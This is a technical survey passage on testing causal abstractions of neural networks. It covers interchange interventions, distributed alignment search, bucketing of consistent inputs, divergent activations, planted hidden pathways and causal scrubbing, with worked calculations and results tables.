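Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for seven possible intermediate variables in each layer: the three single numbers, the three sums of two numbers, and the full sum. Up to layer 4, swaps of single numbers had high IIA. By layer 11, only swaps of the full sum worked. In the layers between, the other six variables all had imperfect scores. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number while it processes the second.

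The full sum had perfect IIA at every layer, but a high-level model with only this variable is trivial. Pîslar and colleagues measure how many inputs a researcher must assign to this trivial model to reach a given IIA. Their combined models divide the inputs into groups and apply a different high-level model to each. For example, the network might start by adding the first two numbers when the first number is small, and start with the last two when it is larger. Inputs that fit no informative model are assigned to the trivial one. The combined model's strength is the share of inputs assigned to informative models.

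They build the groups like this:

1. For each high-level model, run the swap on every ordered pair of inputs. Give each pair of inputs a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, 0.5 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both.
2. Choose a minimum IIA.
3. For each model, add inputs to a group, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, as long as the average weight within the group stays above the minimum.
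4. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs and repeat with the rest.

At layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than their components when the minimum accuracy was set at 0.9 or higher. Pîslar and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. With a minimum of 1, single models covered at most half of these inputs, while two of the combined models covered 75 and 88 per cent. With a minimum of 0.8, every model covered every input, so coverage gave no basis for choosing between them.

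The coverage figures look better than they are, because the method scores only swaps within a group. If two equally large groups cover 88 per cent of inputs, only about 39 per cent of all input pairs fall within a group. The groups are also lists of inputs rather than rules, so they can't be used to predict anything about new inputs.

### Turning successful swaps into a rule

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add the missing prediction step. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every high-level variable. A set of inputs is interchange-consistent if every pair in it is. Geiger and colleagues had used the same criterion to find the inputs on which their model of BERT held exactly. Under that strict criterion, one failed swap is enough to exclude an otherwise good input, so Li and colleagues accept a set,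 which they call a bucket, if at least 98 per cent of its pairs are consistent. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment with an IIA well above chance but below 1.
3. Run the swap on all pairs in a sample and draw a graph that joins the consistent pairs. Search for the largest bucket by starting from each of the ten best-connected inputs. Set that bucket aside and repeat if necessary. The remaining inputs form the last bucket.
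4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to, using either labels that a person can understand or features from a sparse autoencoder.

Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on a task with six symbols. The answer is True if $(o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$ holds, where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ each compare two of the symbols. The network was right 99.7 per cent of the time. They began with a high-level model whose only variable was the final answer, and aligned it with a site in layer 7. IIA was about 0.78. The graph split into two buckets, one where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ was False and one where it was True. When $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is False, the answer is $o_3$, which suggests that the site held $o_3$ instead of the answer.

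A short calculation, which is not in the paper, supports this. Suppose the site holds exactly $o_3$, and the three comparisons are independent and each True half the time. After a swap, the network combines the source's $o_3$ with the base's $o_1 \wedge o_2$, while the high-level model predicts the source's answer. The two disagree when the source's $o_3$ is False and $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is True for exactly one of the inputs:

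$$0.5 \times 2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.19.$$

The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81. The missing variable accounts for most of the shortfall, and noise need not explain much of it.

Li and colleagues then added $o_1 \wedge o_2$ as a variable and found a site where its IIA was almost perfect. At an earlier site, its IIA was imperfect and the buckets depended on $o_1$. These two rounds gave them the whole formula, and they conclude that the network computes it in this form rather than as the equivalent $(o_1 \vee o_3) \wedge (o_2 \vee o_3)$.

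### A noisy mechanism with two others beside it

Pretrained language models can combine several of these problems. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how these models answer questions such as "What does Tim love?" after a list of people and what each one loves. Earlier work had found that models store the position of the relevant pair and then look up the answer there. Most of the evidence came from lists of two or three pairs.

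Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed inputs for which different mechanisms predict different answers. In the base input, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the source input, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The experimenter copies the activations at the last word of the source into the base. If these activations carry Ann's position in the source, which is second, the model should answer jam, the second item in the base. It should answer ale if they carry the name Ann, and pie if they carry a pointer to the source's answer.

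When the list had 20 groups, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from positions close to the predicted one. The model also used the name and the pointer, and how much it used each depended on where the answer was within its group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

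They then built a high-level model that combines all three mechanisms. Its score for the item in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer select. The normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$ spreads the effect of position over neighbouring groups, and its width depends on the position. The weights $w$ come from data. The following scores, averaged over three versions of a task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, compare predicted and actual answer probabilities. A score of 1 means that they are identical:

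| High-level model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Position only, with no spread | 0.44 |
| All groups equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position only, with spread | 0.76 |
| All three mechanisms, position without spread | 0.85 |
| All three mechanisms, position with spread | 0.95 |

Noise and the extra mechanisms both contribute to the shortfall, but how much each explains depends on which is added to the model first. Adding the spread raises the score by 0.32 if position is the only mechanism and by 0.10 if the other two are already in the model. The scores compare averages over 150 swaps with the same three groups, so they don't measure how much individual swaps vary.

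The choice of inputs can hide the extra mechanisms. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with the name or the pointer, Gemma consistently chose the item that both selected. A researcher who tested only such inputs could conclude that position alone explains Gemma's choices.

Li and colleagues applied their recipe to the position hypothesis in Gemma-2-2B, using lists of ten groups. Only 24 per cent of pairs were consistent. The main bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups or the last one. On new inputs, a classifier that used only the group's position selected a region with an IIA of 90 per cent, and one that used sparse autoencoder features selected a region with an IIA of 98 per cent. This difference is evidence for the internal features only if both classifiers select about as many inputs, because a stricter selection can raise IIA by itself. If questions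 about all ten groups are equally common, the position rule covers 40 per cent of inputs and 16 per cent of pairs. Outside that region, the combined model from *Mixing Mechanisms* is more useful than the buckets, because it also predicts what happens in the middle of the list.

### Buckets in which nothing has to change

The third experiment by Li and colleagues shows how a bucket can have a high IIA without supporting the hypothesis. They searched the activations of Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city, using a version of DAS designed to change the language without changing other facts, such as the country or time zone. IIA on new inputs was only 14.3 per cent. The recipe then found one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. A classifier predicted the buckets of new cities with 90 per cent accuracy.

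Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general. Even this may be too strong. If both cities are English-speaking, the high-level model predicts that the answer will stay the same, so a swap that had no effect on the network would count as a success. The same problem affects the bucket in the logic task where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is True, since the answer to every input in it is True. It affects the position buckets much less. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of pairs have different positions, and those swaps should change the answer.

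Critics can object that a hypothesis becomes unfalsifiable if the researcher chooses the inputs where it works. The usual reply is that the researcher must use the classifier to predict which new inputs fall in that region. This protects against buckets that arise by chance, although chance rarely produces large ones. If every swap succeeded or failed like a fair coin toss, the largest perfectly consistent set among 1,000 inputs would usually have eight or nine members.

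Predicting the buckets accurately on new inputs is not enough to show that the hypothesis is true, though. Suppose a network answers every question correctly but ignores the activation that a researcher has aligned with a two-valued concept. All swaps between inputs with the same value succeed, so each value forms a perfect bucket. A classifier that recognises the concept predicts both buckets perfectly on new inputs, and together the buckets cover every input. The hypothesis is still false because the network doesn't use the activation.

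The reply also requires that IIA within the region count only swaps that are supposed to change the answer. Geiger and colleagues took a step towards this with BERT by requiring at least one such swap in each set. Scoring all such swaps separately would be stricter. The hypothesis about list positions can then clearly fail, because it predicts that, for new questions about the first three groups or the last, a swap will move the answer to the source's position. Researchers should also report how many inputs the region covers, since a rule that selects very few can be accurate but nearly useless.

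### When a lower score is more informative

A high IIA can also fail to show which algorithm a model uses. *Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model's activations for the months form a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around this circle. It might instead compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

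The researchers used DAS to find the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, which processes each word's activations separately, IIA was above 95 per cent for both inputs to the sum. Just after it, IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while IIA for the answer was 100 per cent. The results for weekdays and hours were similar. These scores show where Llama combines the inputs, but they can't distinguish between the two algorithms, because both predict the same answers when activations are swapped between questions about months.

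To tell the algorithms apart, the researchers copied activations from months questions into ordinary addition problems. If the activations carry only the final month, copying them from "six months after August" should make Llama answer 2 or perhaps "February". If they carry the sum, Llama should answer 14. Llama gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases and never answered with a month. Questions with the same final month but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. In the reverse test, copying a sum into a question about months, weekdays or hours gave the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, the rate was about the same as Llama's normal accuracy.

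The scores of 40 and 60 per cent are better evidence about the algorithm than the score of 100 per cent, because the competing hypotheses predict different answers to these swaps. A wrong answer of 114 instead of 14 suggests that the copied activations don't specify the hundreds digit, which questions about months never need. Further evidence comes from setting the activations of 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18 to zero, which reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Doing the same to all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

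*Programmable Semantic Interventions* objects that IIA uses only the high-level model's predicted answers. Muratore and Mathis therefore replace that model with a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing among them. For a multiple-choice question, the list contains the four option labels, and the rule is that the answer to the base question should take the position the network chose for the source question. They train a subspace to follow this rule, using the network's own answer probabilities as targets.

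The method usually finds subspaces about as good as those from DAS. These are the highest IIA scores across layers on a standard benchmark:

| Variable | Model | Random subspace | DAS | Answer list and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct option, simple questions | Gemma-2-2B | 33% | 93% | 92% |
| Position of the correct option, science questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 84% | 92% |
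| Carry in two-digit addition | Gemma-2-2B | 26% | 35% | 46% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 65% | 64% |

In a further comparison, the two methods performed about equally well when given the same amount of data and training. A researcher can therefore get a high IIA without proposing any algorithm, which supports the objection to treating a score on one fixed set of swaps as evidence for a particular causal graph. But high-level models with different mechanisms often predict different answers to some other swap, as they did when the Llama researchers moved from months to addition. Researchers can address the objection by looking for such swaps.

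Testing only inputs that the network answers correctly makes IIA easier to interpret, but both studies show that it also removes evidence about what the network represents when it is wrong. When Llama gave the wrong month, the copied activations still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of swaps. Many of its errors therefore arise after the addition, when it converts the sum to a month. In the multiple-choice experiments, Muratore and Mathis tested sources that Gemma had answered wrongly. The base took on the source's wrong answer in 85.9 per cent of pairs when they trained the subspace on Gemma's own probabilities, and in 72.1 per cent when they trained it on the correct answers.

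### Whether failures follow the source or the base

None of these studies uses the full pattern of failures to identify their cause. To do so, a researcher could run many swaps and calculate two success rates for each input, one when it is the source and one when it is the base. As in the noisy toy network, failures follow the source if the swapped activation carries the noise, and the base if the output can bypass that activation. The logic task adds a case where they depend on both:

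| Cause of the failures | IIA | Success rates of individual sources | Success rates of individual bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned activation is noisy | 0.841 | 0 or 1 | 0.841 for all |
| The output bypasses the activation on 31.7% of bases | 0.841 | 0.841 for all | 0.5 or 1 |
| The high-level model lacks $o_1 \wedge o_2$ | 0.813 | 0.25, 0.75 or 1 | 0.625 or 0.875 |

These are calculated values for idealised networks. The 0.5 in the second row comes from swaps where the predicted answer is the same as the base's original answer. If we keep only bases that the network answers correctly and swaps that should change the answer, this rate falls to 0.

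The trained models show similar differences. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments on lists, success depended strongly on the position in the source and very little on the position in the base. That fits a noisy activation, and they separately found that activations for middle positions overlap. Muratore and Mathis found the opposite pattern when they changed the option labels from letters to digits. The base followed the source in 92 to 96 per cent of pairs when only the source had digits, but in only 45 to 49 per cent when the base had digits, although Gemma answered 95 per cent of questions with digit labels correctly. The subspace therefore carries the position, but Gemma doesn't rely on it alone when the options have digit labels.

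The graphs that Li and colleagues use can't show this difference, because they join two inputs only if both swaps succeed. Pîslar and colleagues give one-way successes a weight of 0.5 but don't record which direction worked, though doing so would require no additional swaps.

The pattern of failures narrows down the possible causes but doesn't always identify one, because failures that follow the source can come from overlap or from different effects within a fibre. Success rates for individual inputs also need confidence intervals, since each may rest on only a few swaps. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such causal claims that remains valid no matter when the experimenter stops testing.

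## Whether swapped activations are ones the network would produce

An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's activations on a base input with the corresponding part from a source input. Each part occurs in an ordinary run, but the two may never occur together. If they never do, the intervention puts the network in a state that no input produces, and the resulting output is weaker evidence about the mechanism the network normally uses.

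Variation within a concept value makes a swap more likely to create a combination of activations that the network would not produce on its own. Two activation patterns for "p is True" usually differ because of some other feature of the input, and the rest of the network's activations usually depend on that feature too. A swap then brings in the source's version of the feature while the base's version remains elsewhere. The same mismatch made ordinary swaps and the projected definition give different results for the insurance companies.

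### How a swap leaves the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the set that natural inputs produce. A circle shows how easily this happens. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and all lie at distance $r$ from the origin. The source is $(r, 0)$ and the base is $(0, r)$. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(r, r)$, whose distance from the origin is

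$$\sqrt{r^2+r^2}=r\sqrt{2}.$$

The result lies 41 per cent too far from the centre of the circle, and the opposite swap gives $(0,0)$, the centre. In both results, each coordinate has a normal value but the combination is new. Rotating the axes does not help, because a circle looks the same in every rotated basis. Real networks produce such shapes, as Llama's activations for the months showed.

The same paper proves that swaps of any coordinates between any two points stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built one coordinate at a time by swapping in each value from a point that has it, so if no swap leaves the set, the combination is in the set too. The only convex sets with this property are boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes, so a ball or an ellipse always allows some swap that leaves it. Swapping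 just one concept requires only that every pattern of the swapped part occur with every pattern of the rest.

This definition of divergence is too strict for the noisy network, whose normally distributed noise makes every combination possible, however rare. In practice, researchers measure how far altered activations lie from natural ones. Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance, and subtracted the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. They tested three methods:

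- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups. They ran it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 100 contexts.
- Sparse autoencoders replace an activation with a reconstruction from learned features. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with the originals.
- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared 1,000 swapped activations with natural ones.

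All three exceeded the baseline, even the autoencoders, whose only purpose is to reproduce their input. Divergence is therefore common, but Grant and colleagues stress that it doesn't by itself invalidate a method.

### Which departures matter

If later computation ignores a departure, it can't affect a conclusion about the network's behaviour. Write $\psi$ for the later computation and $X$ for a set of activations. The behavioural null-space contains every change that $\psi$ ignores on that set:

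$$\mathcal{N}(\psi,X)=\{v:\psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all }x\in X\}.$$

For example, if the next layer uses only the difference between two neurons, adding the same number to both changes nothing.

A departure can also be harmless along a direction that the network does use. Suppose an activation is usually near 2 in one context and near 0.3 in another, and later layers respond only to its sign. Swapping 0.3 into the first context creates a new combination of value and context, but the output stays the same because the sign is still positive. In causal abstraction terms, the swap adds a pattern to the fibre that has the same effects as the natural ones. A harmless departure is therefore one where the abstract invariance condition also holds for a pattern that no input produces.

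Pernicious departures change the output through a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations and the score

$$s=[0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5]_+ + [h_2-0.5]_+ + [h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4]_+,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers A if $s$ is positive and B otherwise. The natural patterns for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The third term is zero for all four.

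The average A pattern minus the average B pattern is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B pattern gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5. The answer changes to A, as intended, but the whole score comes from the third term, which the network never uses on natural inputs.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A patterns, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The score returns to 0, so the original success did depend on the departure from natural activations. However, this mixture doesn't occur naturally either, and the network doesn't classify it as A even though it is halfway between two natural A patterns.

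Some departures have no visible effect until the context changes. In a version of this network with a third answer, C, the same patch produces A when a context variable is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the network produces C only when that variable is above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would record a success every time.

Whether such a success is misleading depends on the claim being made. In the slides for their conference talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a" computational pathway that does something from finding "the" pathway that does it. The patch in the example reveals a pathway from the activations to answer A. It is wrong only as an account of how the network normally reaches that answer.

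### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had argued about hidden pathways before anyone measured divergence systematically. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a model's behaviour through a subspace doesn't establish that the model uses that subspace. In an indirect object identification task, swapping a single direction inside a feed-forward layer strongly changed the model's predictions, but swapping the entire layer did not.

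Swapping a single direction in activation space can change a network's output even when swapping all the activations does not. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the concept, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), and we swap only the diagonal direction, in which both coordinates increase together. The source lies further along the diagonal by $\sqrt{2}$, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base and gives (0, 1). The second activation is no longer 0, so the output changes. Swapping both activations gives (1, 0), which leaves the second at 0 and doesn't affect the output.

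In a 2024 reply, the developers of DAS rejected the word "illusion" and described these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They argued that such a case arises when the swapped direction lies partly in the null-space of a component, such as the weights that carry a feed-forward layer's output back to the rest of the model. Ordinary interchange interventions also meet this condition, and nobody considers them illusory.

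The sizes of the layers support this part of the reply. In GPT-2 small, those weights turn 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer have no effect on what follows. Almost any learned direction will lie partly in this null-space, so the condition is far too common to identify misleading swaps. The narrower worry remains, because the second activation in the two-activation example never varies on natural inputs and so cannot be how the network normally uses the concept.

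The two sides then moved closer to agreement. Atticus Geiger, one of the developers who had replied, became a co-author of the published version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). According to its abstract, Makelov and colleagues also explore what additional evidence would show that a patched subspace is faithful. This did not settle how often real interventions succeed through hidden pathways.

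### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful swaps use a hidden pathway, so nobody can check a method for detecting them. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and choosing between "he" and "she". Each added unit computes

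$$a(x)=[u^{\top}x-b]_+,$$

where $x$ is the input to a later feed-forward block, $u$ is a chosen direction, and $b$ is slightly larger than $u^{\top}x$ ever gets on the benchmark's prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on every prompt, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes $x$ unusually far along $u$ switches it on.

Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time and compared each intervention's result when the pathways were on with its result when they were off. If the expected answer appears only when the pathways are on, the intervention has succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in total, including full swaps, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

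The planted pathways were of two broad kinds. Some were visible in single neurons, because they used new units or drove existing neurons beyond their natural range. Others spread the effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its natural range, so only the combination of activations was unusual.

They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the ranges across the four models and two tasks, counting successful interventions only:

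| Detector | Visible in single neurons | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from a local linear fit to natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Effect of adding the departure to natural activations | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance from natural activations in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
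| Hidden-Pathway Contribution | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after a local projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first four tests apply to the activation where the experimenter intervenes. Mahalanobis distance measures how far this activation is from the average, relative to the natural spread in each direction. Grant and colleagues proposed the fourth test to recognise harmless departures. It isolates the unnatural part of the altered activation, adds it to many natural activations and checks whether the network's output changes.

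The two simplest distances often did worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the answer after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. A researcher who discarded the most distant swaps could therefore remove good evidence and keep misleading evidence.

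Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later neurons. It records each later neuron's range over natural runs with the same answer, then repeats the intervention with these neurons held within their ranges and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. This worked well for pathways visible in single neurons, but the test setup partly guaranteed that result, because holding a planted unit at its natural value of zero nearly switches it off.

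The last column is the harder test and matters more for interchange interventions, because a swap naturally combines ordinary parts in unusual ways, as it did on the circle. The projection version first moves later activations towards similar natural ones. This raised the score to at least 0.73 on both Pythia models. On the pronoun task in Qwen, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

### What trained alignments find

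DAS learns its alignment by searching for swaps that produce the predicted answer, whichever pathway produces it. Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways to see which pathways it would use. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in single neurons, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. On the verb task, the share was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2 but between 47 and 76 per cent in Qwen. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the main directions of variation and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. In GPT-2, it still succeeded on 12 to 26 per cent of pronoun examples, always through the planted pathways.

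IIA alone can't reveal this problem, since every one of these swaps counts as a success. But Liu and Chen had made their shortcuts powerful, and the results show only what DAS does when a shortcut is available, not how often training creates one.

Results from unmodified models are more reassuring. With ordinary swaps, mean-difference patches and DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes depended heavily on later neurons outside their natural range. When Liu and Chen barred DAS in Pythia-6.9B from only two directions, the largest direction of variation and the one it had found earlier, none of its 2,232 successes depended heavily on such neurons. This fits the view in the 2024 reply that networks spread genuine information over many directions. In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task showed this dependence under the same restriction. Because the mechanism is not known, these are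 only possible cases of success through the wrong mechanism.

The same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathway was visible in single neurons, but at most 2.6 per cent when it came from unusual combinations. Later work therefore partly supports both sides of the dispute. Makelov and colleagues were right that a search can find a pathway the model doesn't use but, as argued in the reply, success in an unexpected subspace is not enough to infer that the search has found one. It remains unknown how common the less visible kind of pathway is in ordinary models.

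### Keeping swaps close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent divergence during the training of DAS. For each swap, they found natural inputs that already had the high-level values the swap should create, and averaged the activations those inputs produced. Their counterfactual latent loss penalised the distance between the swapped activation and this average. The loss reduced divergence while preserving accuracy when they applied it to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model. They had to generate additional inputs for this experiment because the original dataset contained few with the required combinations of values.

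A modified version of the loss penalises only the directions aligned with concepts. Grant and colleagues tested it on simulated activations with ten classes, two relevant features and sixteen dimensions of noise. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007. The loss also improved IIA when they trained an alignment on one group of classes and tested it on another. Across 30 trained alignments, IIA tended to be lower when the distance was larger, and distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA. But those alignments came from only three training methods, so other differences between the methods may explain part of the correlation.

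The loss suits a concept whose values each have one typical activation pattern. If the patterns for a value form a circle, their average is the centre, which the network never produces. The loss also penalises harmless and pernicious departures alike.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in later layers while training DAS on GPT-2. On the pronoun task with the more visible planted pathways, the share of successes that relied on those pathways fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The overall success rate also fell, from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent, but the lower score was better evidence about the model's own mechanism. The penalty failed when they also barred DAS from the genuine directions, as almost all of its remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

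A simpler option is to flag suspicious interventions afterwards. Nadaf's (2026) *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the models that score answers during language-model training, flags any activation with a Mahalanobis distance above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is below 10 per cent of the original difference in score, and as pernicious otherwise. If more than 30 per cent of the tested components are pernicious, the library warns that the results are unreliable.

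This test is easy to apply, but the threshold needs adjusting. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions a typical activation has a distance of about 64. A threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the calculation rescales the distance or uses far fewer dimensions. The second rule is also doubtful, because a genuine mechanism should have a large effect too.

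Researchers can at least compare their interventions with natural variation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does so for Gemma 3.

The altered activations in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Pairs of natural activations varied in length by about as much, but their cosine similarity was usually at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. A better argument from the same experiment is that interventions moved activations by similar amounts at several positions in the text but had the effect at only one, which general disruption would not explain.

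### When a failed swap does not refute the model

A mismatch can also make a correct high-level model fail. Suppose a network has activations $a=X+n$ and $c=n$, where $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and $n$ is independent noise with standard deviation 1. The network outputs the sign of $a-c$. The noise cancels on every ordinary run, so the output always equals $X$.

Suppose a researcher aligns $X$ with $a$. After a swap, the network computes

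$$a_s-c_b=X_s+n_s-n_b,$$

where $s$ marks the source and $b$ the base. The two noise terms no longer cancel, and IIA is only 0.760. The noisy network from earlier would have the same score if its noise had a standard deviation of 1.41, but there the noise also causes errors on ordinary runs. Here the high-level model "the output is $X$" is right on every ordinary run, and the swap creates the errors.

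The alignment is still not exact, because patterns of $a$ with the same $X$ have different effects. Swapping the direction $a-c$ instead would raise IIA to 1. But in a trained network, the natural patterns may curve so that no rotation can separate them, and resampling activations from other natural runs can create the same mismatch.

Matching each source to its base helps to identify the cause. When the two have the same noise, IIA rises to 1 in this network and stays at 0.760 in the noisy one. Researchers can't observe the noise directly in a trained network, but they can choose sources whose other activations resemble the base's and compare their IIA with that of random sources. A clear rise suggests that mismatched activations caused some of the failures. It supports a narrower claim about how the network behaves on natural inputs, though the exact abstraction still fails.

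## Statistical tests for a failed abstraction

Most interchange interventions change the concept's value and check whether the output matches the prediction. Exact realisation also implies that if two inputs have the same value of a concept, swapping the activations aligned with it should leave the high-level output unchanged, because all activation patterns that realise the same value have the same effects. A forward pass is deterministic, so one changed output refutes exact realisation. Statistics are needed to estimate how often such changes happen and to decide what to conclude if none has been observed.

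### Swaps between inputs with the same value

In the noisy network, $h = X + n$ and the output is the sign of $h$, which matches $X$ on 84.1 per cent of inputs. Swapping $h$ between two inputs with the same $X$ changes the output when exactly one of the two activations has the wrong sign. The probability of this is

$$2 \times 0.841 \times 0.159 \approx 0.27.$$

If the inputs have different values of $X$, the output changes when both signs are right or both are wrong, which happens 73 per cent of the time. The two rates together are more informative than either alone, because an activation unrelated to $X$ would give the same rate for both kinds of swap.

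The same-value test compares the network's outputs before and after the intervention, so it can disagree with IIA. If the network answers the base wrongly and the source's activation corrects it, the test counts a change but IIA counts a success. Keeping only bases that the network answers correctly lowers the rate of change from 0.27 to 0.159.

The rate is 0.27 if the researcher aligns $X$ with $h$, which gives overlap, and also if they align it with the pair of neurons that hold $X$ and $n$, which gives a within-value difference. The rate is zero if they align $X$ with the neuron that holds only $X$, because the swap then replaces a number with the same number. Under that alignment, which was the example of partial coverage, the high-level model is wrong on 15.9 per cent of inputs, and no same-value swap can detect the error.

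The test can also miss overlap, but only if the overlapping values have the same effects. The simplest example is an activation that the network ignores. It passes every same-value swap but fails every swap that should change the answer, so researchers need both kinds of swap.

Same-value swaps also miss some differences between activations that stand for the same value. In the conjunction network, the activations 0.94 and 0.60 both stand for "p is True", but their effects differ only when they are inserted into a base where p is False and q is True. A same-value swap never does this, because its base must also have p True. All the same-value swaps therefore succeed, although the alignment is not exact.

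A stricter version takes two sources with the same value, inserts each into the same third input, and compares the two outputs. In the conjunction network, this exposes the fault when the third input has p False and q True. This version tests the abstract invariance condition more closely, because that condition covers every context. In the noisy network, it again gives a rate of 0.27.

Same-value swaps can change the output even when the variation causes no errors on ordinary runs. In the network whose two noise terms cancel, these swaps change the output 24 per cent of the time, although the network answers every input correctly.

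### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends same-value swaps to every part of a hypothesis at once. The researcher states which parts of the network correspond to which high-level variables, but doesn't have to say how an activation encodes a value. The procedure only needs to know whether two inputs have the same value. For hierarchical equality, it works like this:

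1. Draw a reference input, for example one where the first pair matches, the second doesn't, and the answer is False.
2. For the activation that supposedly holds the answer, draw another input with the same answer. It may be one where only the second pair matches.
3. For the activations that supposedly hold $Y_1$, draw an input with the same $Y_1$ as the input from step 2. Do the same separately for $Y_2$.
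4. For everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant, use activations from random inputs.
5. Run the network on this mixture, record its loss against the reference input's label, and average over many repetitions.

If the hypothesis is right, random resampling should leave the average loss unchanged. Redwood Research reports the result on a scale where 100 per cent is the original loss and 0 per cent is the loss after shuffling the labels. Random resampling keeps each component's activations within their usual range but breaks their connection to the current input, whereas setting a component to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

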